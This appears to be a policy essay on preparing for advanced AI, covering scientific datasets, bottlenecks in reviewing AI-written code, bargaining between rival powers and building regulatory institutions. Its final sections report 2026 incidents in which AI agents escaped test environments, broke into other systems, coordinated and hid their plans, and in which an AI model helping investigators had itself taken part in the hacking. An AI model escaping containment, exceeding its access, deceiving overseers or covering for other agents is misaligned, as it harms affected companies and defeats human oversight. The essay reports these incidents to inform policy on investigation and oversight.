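In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project in Texas called Cyc to give computers common sense. His team wrote down everyday knowledge by hand as logical statements, for example that people who have died stay dead. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 350 person-years. By most accounts it took around 2,000, cost some $200 million and produced tens of millions of statements.

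Language models later learned much of the same knowledge from text that people had written for other reasons. Lenat argued until his death in 2023 that AI still needed explicit rules, because people can check each step in a chain of logic. Cyc may still prove useful for that, but as a store of common sense it resembles the rulebook in the table. It would also have been expensive to replace, which again shows that replacement cost is a poor measure of value.

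Genome sequencing is a mixed case. The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost roughly $2.7 billion. Sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, about $10 million in 2006 and well under $1,000 by the early 2020s. Machines bought in 2001 to sequence many genomes were soon obsolete.

But the project's main product, a reference sequence, became more useful as sequencing got cheaper. The new machines read DNA in short fragments, and software works out where each fragment belongs by comparing it with the reference. Cheap sequencing also filled public databases with protein sequences from thousands of species, which AlphaFold needs to predict protein structures.

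UK Biobank, a British health study, did well to collect early what nobody could collect later and to defer a measurement that was getting cheaper. Between 2006 and 2010, it recruited 500,000 volunteers, froze samples of their blood and began to follow their health. Sequencing all their genomes at the 2006 price would have cost about $5 trillion. UK Biobank waited, and in 2023 it released nearly all the genomes, which it could by then link to more than a decade of medical records.

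### Measurements, formats and unexpected uses

These cases differ most clearly in whether the asset recorded something about the world that later AI could not get elsewhere. The protein archive did, but Cyc recorded what most adults know, which turned out to be widely available on the internet.

Even a genuine record can lose its value if a computer can check answers for itself, as happened in Go. DeepMind's first champion program learned partly from games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned in 2017 by playing against itself and beat the earlier program by 100 games to none. A computer can use the rules of Go to determine who has won, but it has no comparable rule for checking a predicted protein, so someone has to check the prediction by measurement.

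Openness matters less for survival than people often claim. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* describes older crystal databases that editors compiled by hand over many lifetimes of work, funded partly by selling access. One of them, the Cambridge Structural Database, has more than 1.4 million structures and is still in use. Opening Cyc's rules to everyone probably would not have saved them. Openness does let more people find uses for the data. About 450 other databases take data from the protein archive, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. Its structures have also been used to train neural networks, a use nobody had in mind when depositing them in 1971.

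Formats also matter less than what people record. *Reformulation of the protein databank* points out that the protein archive's original design makes some large-scale searches awkward. Converting the files fixes this, and AI makes conversion easier every year. A missing measurement is much harder to repair, and if a laboratory never noted the temperature, better software cannot recover it. Laboratories have often produced data on biologic drugs, such as antibodies, under different conditions, according to a vice president at the drug company Amgen whom Amsen quotes. This limits how well a model trained on one company's data works at another. People who collect data now should probably worry less about choosing the perfect format and more about writing down exactly what they did.

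Reasoning from one famous success is risky because most archives are never used to train a Nobel-winning model. *Data‐Driven Materials Science* describes large, well-labelled sets of experimental data as rare. Someone proposing "the next Protein Data Bank" should be able to say which predictions fail today for lack of data, and why nobody could get the data more cheaply three years from now.

### Programmes that bet on data and laboratories

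OpenBind has a good answer to the first of these questions. The project, based at the Diamond Light Source near Oxford, measures how small molecules attach to proteins and how strongly. In June 2025, the British government committed up to £8 million to its first phase. According to Amsen, the project hopes that other facilities will join and that together they will eventually solve half a million structures, which it will deposit in the Protein Data Bank.

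At the archive's historical average of $100,000 each, half a million structures would cost $50 billion. OpenBind may be able to produce them for far less because its researchers can soak many crystals of the same protein in different compounds and automate much of the work. As of April 2026, OpenBind had not published its first dataset, although OpenFold's developers had agreed to test their models on it.

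Ligand-AI, which the drug company Pfizer leads with the Structural Genomics Consortium, is producing public data on how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. Aled Edwards, who runs the consortium, told Amsen that a medicine takes 10 to 20 years from the discovery of its target and that AI may cut the first year to six months. That would save 2.5% to 5% of the total time, so a larger gain would have to come from drug candidates that fail less often in trials.

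The United States has a much broader programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by order in November 2025. It is meant to connect the government's scientific data with supercomputers, AI models and robotic laboratories. The Department of Energy runs it and announced more than $320 million of early investments in December 2025. The order asked for a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, or by late August 2026. The overall goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. A goal that distant is hard to test, and it isn't clear from early funding announcements whether combining the data has led to discoveries that would otherwise have been missed.

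The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The Launch Sequence* in August 2025. The project began as a list of proposals without a budget of its own. One proposal was to measure a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) to help AI find new antibiotics. Another was to spend $100 million using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of widely used open-source code in safer programming languages by 2030.

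The case for the peptide measurements is that many later models could use them. AI does the rewriting more cheaply each year, so the only good reason to hurry with it is that attackers are also getting better AI. Watney argues that markets alone will not supply enough projects like AlphaFold, and that governments should encourage them with public datasets, places to test new systems, prizes and promises to buy the results.

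Building an automated laboratory is a bet on the ability to make new measurements rather than on any particular dataset. Researchers at Berkeley reported in 2023 that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists then argued that its software had misread the X-ray patterns of what it made, and that it had discovered no new materials.

A more encouraging result came in February 2026, when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for Ginkgo's robots to test. The best of these lowered the cost of making a protein to 40% below the previous record. The companies reported this result themselves, and the problem had an easily measured answer. But it shows a model choosing experiments and learning from them over several rounds, each of which needed robots that had already been built.

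### Will better AI need less data?

Synthetic data, which AI generates to train other AI, could in principle replace some of these measurements. AlphaFold improved by training on predictions from an earlier version of the network. That version had learned from measured structures, and the researchers kept only its high-confidence predictions, so the synthetic data got more out of the measurements but did not replace them. Synthetic data can go much further in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the result.

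Better AI might also learn from fewer examples. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation as people do to learn, so there seems to be plenty of room for improvement. Watney notes that it is unclear whether AI is getting better at learning from little data, and that much of what experts know exists in no standard form.

A dataset can stay valuable even as models learn more efficiently. Suppose accuracy improves by the same amount each time either the data or the efficiency of learning grows tenfold. The British government expects OpenBind's full dataset to be about 20 times as large as everything people collected in the previous fifty years. A 20-fold gain in efficiency would improve accuracy about as much as adding that data, and doing both would improve it about twice as much. The data lose their value only if the model is already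 good enough for the job, or if they mostly repeat what it has seen. Ola Engkvist, a computational chemist at AstraZeneca, told Amsen that the bottleneck is the diversity of the data, including data from failed experiments.

The most serious objection to me-too projects is that AI could choose better experiments than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once thinking is abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing the most useful experiments. A dataset that people planned in 2026 might then look clumsy. This is a strong reason to postpone large-scale measurement of anything that will be just as easy to measure later, but a weaker reason to postpone freezing blood, sampling this winter's sewage or building a flexible laboratory, because AI-designed experiments would need those samples and that laboratory.

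This suggests that the detection network described at the start of the report should freeze part of every sewage sample. The laboratory could run cheap standard tests now and postpone detailed sequencing until it costs less or an outbreak makes the old samples worth examining. The samples would take up some freezer space, but nobody would have to guess in 2027 which data will be useful to an AI in 2031.

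### Data that also help attackers

Data that make AI much more capable also help people who would use it to do harm, and such data can't be taken back once they are public. For example, measurements of which mutations help a virus spread could improve vaccines, but they could also be used to train a model that helps someone design a more dangerous virus.

Developers can leave the riskiest data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its Evo 2 model on DNA from across the tree of life but excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This works only while others cannot easily add the missing data, so the case for open access is much weaker for dangerous viruses than for ordinary proteins.

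Drug companies have developed a partial alternative because they want to keep their data secret. In federated learning, each organisation trains a copy of a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Ten companies tried this between 2019 and 2022 in a project called MELLODDY. It worked, but a former AstraZeneca scientist told Amsen that companies that contributed a lot of data got little benefit, and less than those that contributed a little. Companies with the best data therefore have a weak incentive to join. With dangerous data, the finished model may also give people the ability that the secrecy was meant to withhold.

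### Getting AI help a few months sooner

Some preparation lets people use AI sooner without producing any data about the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples are well-scoped questions, software that helps a model work through a particular kind of task, AI systems secure enough for sensitive work, and simpler procurement rules. They think that using AI even a few months sooner could be enormously useful, and could determine whether AI that can help with a problem is available before the problem arises.

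Suppose AI capacity doubles every four months. It then grows eightfold a year, which is between the fivefold and 25-fold growth in their two scenarios. A ministry that uses current AI has twice the AI capacity of one whose AI is four months old, and eight times that of one whose AI is a year old.

It matters a great deal whether the delay happens once or every time. Take a year that begins when a useful model first appears, and add up the help that a ministry receives by the end:

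| Access | Total help over the year |
|---|---|
| Every new model at once | 7 |
| Nothing for four months, then every new model at once | 6 |
| Always four months behind | 3 |

A ministry that starts late loses only a seventh of the total, because AI is much weaker at the beginning of the year than at the end, but one that is always four months behind loses more than half. A ministry should therefore care less about approving one model quickly than about having a process for approving each new version in days. This assumes that a company will sell it the newest model. Doubling the capacity also does not make the answers twice as good if returns are logarithmic, as Ord assumes.

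Fast approval is safe only if the ministry can tell whether a new model is good enough. For the detection network, staff could list the questions they expect to ask, such as which of this week's samples look unusual for the season and which neighbouring sites to test next. They could collect past cases with known answers, including false alarms, and keep them private so that no model can train on them. When a new model comes out, they could test it on these cases in an afternoon.

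Benchmarks need new test cases because models will eventually answer all the old ones correctly. CASP, the protein-structure prediction contest, has stayed useful for three decades partly because experimenters keep supplying new structures.

Decision-makers also have to be willing to use AI advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but often choose advisers who are loyal or familiar to them. They worry that officials will likewise follow an AI's advice only when it agrees with their intuition. A minister who has seen a system handle small decisions well for two years has better reason to trust it with a large one, and nobody can build that experience at the last minute.

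There is some evidence that learning to use AI takes months, even for enthusiasts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that paid for unlimited use of AI tools and whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double the number of code changes they completed. The company reached the target only in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes a month, compared with 21.2 before the announcement. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

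The models improved during the same months, so practice does not explain the whole rise. He and colleagues cannot separate the two effects cleanly, and their main estimate attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI rather than the full doubling. They also found that AI raised output by about 44% in collections of code created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. Still, the result suggests that tidying up old systems could be useful preparation.

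### More code than people can review

At the same company, the number of code changes roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded mostly by automating review. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

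The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. Some of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, in which case AI was already a substitute for it. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and such problems can take years to appear.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports survey evidence that developers who use AI review still struggle with the number of changes, although this may be because those with the most to review are the quickest to adopt it.

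*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. That gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors appropriately, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how people treat its code. But for developers who run fleets of agents, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Errors in this kind of code could affect how later AI behaves.

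The delay continues after review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The effect shrank at nearly every step from writing code to releasing a product:

| Stage | Output with all the AI tools, compared with none |
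|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

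Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, well below one, so the two are strong complements. Jones and Tonetti's two-task formula, with this elasticity and both tasks equally important at the start, implies that if AI raises the output of code 2.8-fold, finished work rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling the human effort would have raised finished work by 21% before AI, but would raise it by 83% after the 2.8-fold increase in code.

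Anything that helps people judge AI's work faster gains value until AI writes code that needs less checking or takes over the later steps. Suppose the detection network's AI raises 50 alerts a week and each takes an epidemiologist four hours to investigate. Three epidemiologists working 35 hours a week can investigate 26. A model that raises 500 alerts would not help them, but with a few years of records showing which kinds of alert turned out to be real, they could choose the 26 most likely to be real.

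## Which institutions need to exist beforehand?

Once the epidemiologists have picked the alerts most likely to be real, somebody needs the authority to act on what they find. That usually means a public health agency with a budget, a legal right to hospital data and staff whom ministers trust. AI could probably draft the law for such an agency in an afternoon, but drafting is a small part of the work, as it was for the treaty in the earlier example.

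Besides slow negotiations and long training, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives three reasons to set up institutions early: early precedents last, people in powerful positions are hard to replace quickly, and rivals will agree to share power only while none of them knows who will win. A fourth reason, from Watney, is that governments make most of their large policy changes in short bursts.

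### Early precedents

The Outer Space Treaty dates from 1967, two years before anyone walked on the moon. It bars countries from claiming territory in space and has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by around 2027, and governments are now working out rules on autonomous weapons. They think both could still apply during an intelligence explosion, when countries may be able to mine asteroids and build armies of drones.

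Early rules last because changing them requires agreement from people who have come to depend on them. A country that benefits from a treaty can refuse to amend it, and companies that have invested under a law will lobby to keep it. Legislatures are also slow. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bad federal law on AI would probably stay in force for years.

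Not every early rule lasts, however. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put lunar mining under an international regime, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union joined it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty may have survived because it required its members to give up so little at the time. If so, the best precedents to set now are in areas where few people yet have much to lose, such as property claims on asteroids.

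### People who will still be in office

A US presidential term lasts four years. If the decisive part of the transition lasts one year and could start at any time, the chance that a new term begins during it is only one in four. If the decisive part lasts three years, the chance rises to three in four. If no new term begins, Americans will go through the whole period with a president they chose before it started.

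MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about chief executives, who typically stay for a similar time and take months or years to replace. Different leaders would use superintelligence for different ends, from broad cooperation to personal gain, so MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting early to put more responsible people in these positions. This advice is hard to follow because nobody knows which term will matter, and each party thinks its own candidate is the responsible one. It may be easier to agree on limits that would apply to any office-holder.

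Expert staff are also hard to hire quickly. Winter and Bullock report that AI companies can pay orders of magnitude more than governments, and that American government hiring is outdated and slow. They suggest a "reserve corps" of industry experts the government could call on in an emergency. Security clearances cause further delay. Watney points out that many of the best researchers at AI companies were born abroad, and that the United States has no quick way to clear them for classified discussions.

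### A sure 20% or a 20% chance of everything

The United States and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both could gain from such a deal, because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything. They would need to agree before either succeeds, because the winner would have no reason to share.

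A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of getting all of them give a country the same share on average, so a country that cared only about its average share would be indifferent between them. It would prefer the guarantee if it were risk-averse, meaning that each additional slice of resources is worth less to it than the one before.

A simple way to represent this is to set the value of a share equal to the square root of its percentage. Controlling 100% is then worth 10, and a 20% chance of it is worth 2. A sure 4% is also worth 2, so the country should accept any guaranteed share above 4% over that gamble. A probability *p* of controlling everything is worth the same as a sure share of *p*². The next table applies this to two rivals.

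| Chance that the leader wins | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As the winner becomes clearer, the room for a deal shrinks, and it disappears when the result is certain. This assumes both sides agree about the odds. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, so no deal is possible.

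Most people are more cautious about money than the square root implies. Economists measure this caution with an index of relative risk aversion. The index is 0.5 for the square root, while the American cost-benefit guidelines that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite use 1.4. But those guidelines concern ordinary incomes. A ruler who wants supremacy may value the last 20% of the world more than the first 20%, and would then prefer the gamble.

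Even rivals who are indifferent to risk should make a deal if racing is dangerous enough. If the race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster for both, their expected shares add up to 90% of the prize, and an agreement that removed the danger would give them the other 10% to divide. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise argue that a smaller share of a very rich world could be worth more than the expected winnings from a race.

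Making the winner keep its promise is harder, because the winner would be the more powerful side and would gain by breaking the agreement. The deal would need safeguards that the winner could not easily remove, such as inspectors from both countries or essential data centres on each other's territory, and those would take time to set up.

The argument also applies within a country. Today, almost all Americans might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that kind of power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose restrictions and more means to do so.

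### Plans that are ready when a crisis comes

Within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik in 1957, the United States had founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and had passed a law to fund science education. Watney gives two later examples, the overhaul of domestic security after 11 September 2001 and the biosecurity laws that followed that autumn's anthrax attacks. In each case policy hardly changed for years and then changed a great deal at once, a pattern political scientists call punctuated equilibrium. Watney thinks AI policy is likely to follow a similar pattern, perhaps after a major cyberattack, a child safety crisis or a sudden advance by a Chinese company.

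Legislators in a crisis have little time to develop new proposals, so they use existing ones. President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and it included surveillance powers that officials had sought unsuccessfully in the 1990s. Congress may therefore adopt a ready plan whether or not it is good. Watney warns that if nobody has prepared well-vetted options, the result could be panic, symbolic laws or rules written by industry.

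Some of this preparation could wait for better AI. Writing a bill and checking it against existing law is mostly thinking, so AI may soon do it in hours. But a senator's staff are unlikely to rely on a bill from people they met last week, even if AI has drafted it well. Anyone preparing for such a moment should probably spend less effort on polishing the text and more on relationships and on testing ideas with the agencies that would carry them out.

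### Building capacity while holding back rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, combine several of these concerns into a strategy they call radical optionality. Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the capacity to regulate well later, meaning the staff, information and legal powers they would need. The argument rests on four assumptions:

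1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what harm or good it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology this important to national security will eventually require some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

The strategy separates preparations that keep choices open from measures that would commit a government too early:

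| Area | Adopt now | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Reports to government, published safety plans, protection for whistleblowers | Bans on research, or licences that require proof of safety first |
| Definitions | Let an agency decide which models count as "frontier" and update the definition | Fixed thresholds written into law |
| State laws in the US | Override them narrowly, once a federal rule exists | Override them broadly in advance |
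| Government powers | Testing, hiring, security standards, sharing information with allies | Much wider emergency powers |

The first institutions needed are those that get information out of AI companies. A public safety plan lets academics and other outsiders check a company's promises, while a confidential report can include details that would help competitors or attackers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would add independent audits once these reporting systems work.

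Whistleblowers matter because a company can endanger the public without breaking any law. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan federal bill that would protect anyone who tells the appropriate agency about a substantial and specific danger.

One proposal is to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a basis in law, more money and a wider mandate so that it can test models. Another is for the government to write voluntary standards for protecting AI models from theft, and it could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Some rules could take effect only after a specified event. For example, a law might require stronger security once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, but this would work only if somebody could test for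 that ability.

Winter and Bullock oppose broad limits on state laws because such limits would be hard to undo. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. If it had passed and no federal law had followed, the country would have had neither state nor federal AI rules when it needed them.

They would spend almost without limit on preparation. In their view, a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth taking if it has a 5% chance of improving the outcome. This is the weakest part of the essay, because governments have a limited number of AI experts and limited political capital, so a measure must be better than the other uses of both, not just better than nothing. The 5% is also of little use to a minister without an estimate of how large the improvement would be.

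### Replies to four objections

Officials with new regulatory tools may be tempted to use them too soon. Winter and Bullock accept this danger and rely on elected politicians to prevent it. They also point out that testing models and hiring experts do not in themselves give an agency power to ban anything.

Flexible rules may be less democratic, because an agency that can change a definition quickly may do so with less public input. One reply is that an unprepared government may do something far less democratic in an emergency, such as taking over AI development in secret.

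Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because governments could abuse them. They describe a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in contract negotiations. As a further safeguard, they suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

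Winter and Bullock note that the two best-known proposals for private governance both rely on a competent public office to license or supervise the private regulators. An industry group also cannot force a company to obey a standard when billions of dollars are at stake. Some people think private standards and auditors could do the job better than government, and Winter and Bullock agree that private governance has advantages.

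These replies are strongest for the modest measures and weaker on oversight. Elected politicians can restrain an overeager agency, but the dispute with Anthropic involved a department under an elected president, so restraint would have to come from courts, Congress and technical limits on government AI.

### Watney's programme at Coefficient Giving

Caleb Watney quotes *Radical Optionality* with approval and now has a philanthropic budget to pursue similar aims. In July 2026 he announced that he was building a public policy team at Coefficient Giving to strengthen the institutions that will handle the transition. The team will support new institutions, prepare policies for moments when change becomes possible, and build bipartisan coalitions so that the next administration does not undo everything.

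He expects many corrections rather than one master plan, because expert opinion changes quickly. Two or three years earlier, AI safety researchers generally wanted companies to train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is the opposite, because the same research can teach a model how to evade safety measures. A law written in 2023 might have required training that many experts would now advise against.

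Watney gives a cost only for CAISI, which he estimates would need about $84 million a year to be able to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan. He doesn't break the figure down, but if two-thirds of it went on staff costing $350,000 each, it would pay for 160 people. The total is very small for the federal government, and Watney blames inertia and low political interest for the failure to spend it. Winter and Bullock write that Britain gives its AI Security Institute (AISI) roughly ten times as much as CAISI receives.

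Several of Watney's other proposals would fill gaps that money alone has not filled:

- An accident investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which would reconstruct what went wrong in accidents and near misses.
- An observatory that uses very large amounts of computing power to find out how far the strongest models can go on dangerous tasks, which would give others more time to prepare defences.
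- A reserve of engineers who can get security clearances quickly and move between AI companies and government.
- More technical staff for Congress, partly so that it can oversee how the executive branch uses AI.

Watney also suggests building some bodies outside government and absorbing them later, or having two or three organisations try different approaches to the same task. If three organisations each have an independent 50% chance of success, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice they would compete for the same few experts, whom he considers scarcer than money.

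### Reasons to wait before building institutions

Early rules often fit the wrong technology. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and add copy protection. Soon people were copying music on personal computers, which the law did not cover. Winter and Bullock also cite California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying system, not counting earlier research and experiments. In Europe, the AI Act regulates models rather than companies, and it is often unclear when changing an old model creates a new one.

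A new agency may also come to serve the industry it oversees, especially if it depends on companies for information or its staff hope to work for them later. A later government can undo years of preparation by abolishing the agency or dropping its rules, and the experts who leave may not return. The Biden administration's reporting rule never took effect because the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

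New powers can outlast the people who created them, which is a reason for caution even if current officials are trustworthy. A well-meaning government could build an excellent system for monitoring AI companies, and its successor could use it to favour its own allies.

Better AI could also help people design better institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to devise more effective regulation and identify policies worth repealing. They also describe AI negotiators that could share their countries' secrets, agree on a deal and then forget everything else. Human diplomats can't do that, so an organisation designed around them in 2027 might look clumsy by 2031. Reforming it might then be harder than starting again, because its staff and supporters would defend it.

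### When delaying the rules works

Building capacity first deals well with the problem of outdated rules, because experts who understand AI can adapt to new kinds of systems in a way that a fixed threshold cannot. This approach also leaves room for better institutional designs. But some of the problem remains, because even a reporting requirement must define which companies have to report, and that definition can become outdated.

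The strategy does less to protect an agency from its opponents. Few voters or businesses would miss a small office that only tests models. A legal basis makes the office harder to close, and support from both parties helps more, but neither protects it much from a hostile government that cuts its budget.

A government that builds capacity before legislating may act too late. In an invented example, a good rule that arrives in time is worth 100, a badly fitting one is worth −20, and no rule in time is worth 0. If the government legislates now with a 40% chance of getting the rule right, the expected value is 40 − 12, or 28. If it first builds enough capacity to raise that chance to 90%, a rule that arrives in time has an expected value of 90 − 2, or 88. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of still legislating in time is above 28/88, or about 32%.

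A government that waits without building capacity ends up worse off, unless the right rule becomes clearer on its own. In a very fast transition, even a capable government might have less than a 32% chance of passing a law in time. Rules that take effect automatically after a specified event could help in that case, because legislators would do the slow work of passing them beforehand.

Capacity also gives a government some of the power that critics fear. An office that sees every new model before release learns much about what rivals and citizens could do with it, and its government can use that position to decide who else gets access. The United States did something close to this in 2026.

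### Watchdogs after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic and Meta reported similar but smaller incidents. Some of the institutions that Watney and others want already existed, so the response to these incidents is a partial test of whether building them early helps.

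METR had been preparing for years. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, it had run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In May it published a risk report for which four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some involving escapes from test environments.

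After the July disclosure, OpenAI invited three investigators from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to its offices. They started on 29 July, and METR published their 91-page report in August. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* calls it the most comprehensive account of the incident so far, with new details of how the agents coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret.

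OpenAI controlled the investigation, however. It initially offered two days, then invited the team back twice, for six days in total. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they learned about the agents' complex organisation only on the last day. A two-day investigation would probably have produced a much poorer report. OpenAI also limited the detailed investigation to part of the agents' activity in one week of the two-month incident. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

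The investigators also lacked time to read the more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts themselves, so they relied on AI models, which often accepted the rogue agents' explanations too readily. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one of those models had taken part in the hacking. The team was not confident that it would have noticed if that model had lied. AI had again made a large investigation possible, but people had too little capacity to check the results.

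METR says in a footnote to its report that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. An investigator who needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it, though the report was unflattering and the footnote doesn't show that METR softened its findings. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that AI companies could give outsiders the kind of access that nuclear and aviation companies already provide. METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data.

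Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, had staff, money and relationships with AI companies, but it relied on voluntary access. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In September, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. The request may have had a sound security purpose, but it meant that a foreign government could limit what the institute saw just when agents had begun breaking into real systems.

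AISI regained at least some access within weeks. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that these models included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If ministers had had to create the institute that autumn, it would have had no scientists ready to start.

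AISI also began working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. That work started only after the summer, so AISI's existence did not guarantee that a response plan was ready.

Britain was also able to use existing legislation. The government is considering how to include reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, which ministers had planned for other reasons. In October it also promised another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These decisions fit Watney's account of short bursts, in which crises expand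 whatever already exists.

### The White House accord

The main American measure devised after the incidents was a voluntary one-page accord on AI safety, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

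The companies promised to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). An internal team at each company will check that the controls work, and an external auditor will check them independently. The administration also created a task force, due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by about the start of February 2027.

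The accord had no detailed timetable at first. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set one, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

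METR investigated and published within about two months of the disclosure, whereas the accord's first auditors were due more than five months after it. This supports the case for building investigators early, although METR examined one incident at one company and the accord is supposed to create continuing checks at six. If the auditors turn out to be independent and can see what they need, the accord could achieve more than a single investigation, despite starting later.

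The accord may also depend on earlier preparation. Its signatories need auditors who understand advanced AI, and many people with that experience work at organisations such as METR or have trained at government institutes. A promise to hire an auditor by the end of December is much easier to keep if people have already spent three years learning how to audit these systems.

It is harder to tell whether the older institutions made anyone safer. METR's report in May described earlier escapes, yet OpenAI's agents still went undetected for two months. Without METR, OpenAI might have invited another group or published only its own account, but nobody can know what would have happened. The British and American responses also reflect the two governments' different views on regulation, so comparing them is weak evidence of the value of early preparation by itself.

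Better evidence should come in 2027. If the auditors can examine internal logs, choose what to investigate and publish findings that companies dislike, the accord will have created real oversight. If a company misses a deadline and faces no consequences, the accord will resemble the voluntary standards that Winter and Bullock warn about. The next serious incident will also show whether outsiders get access more quickly and on better terms.

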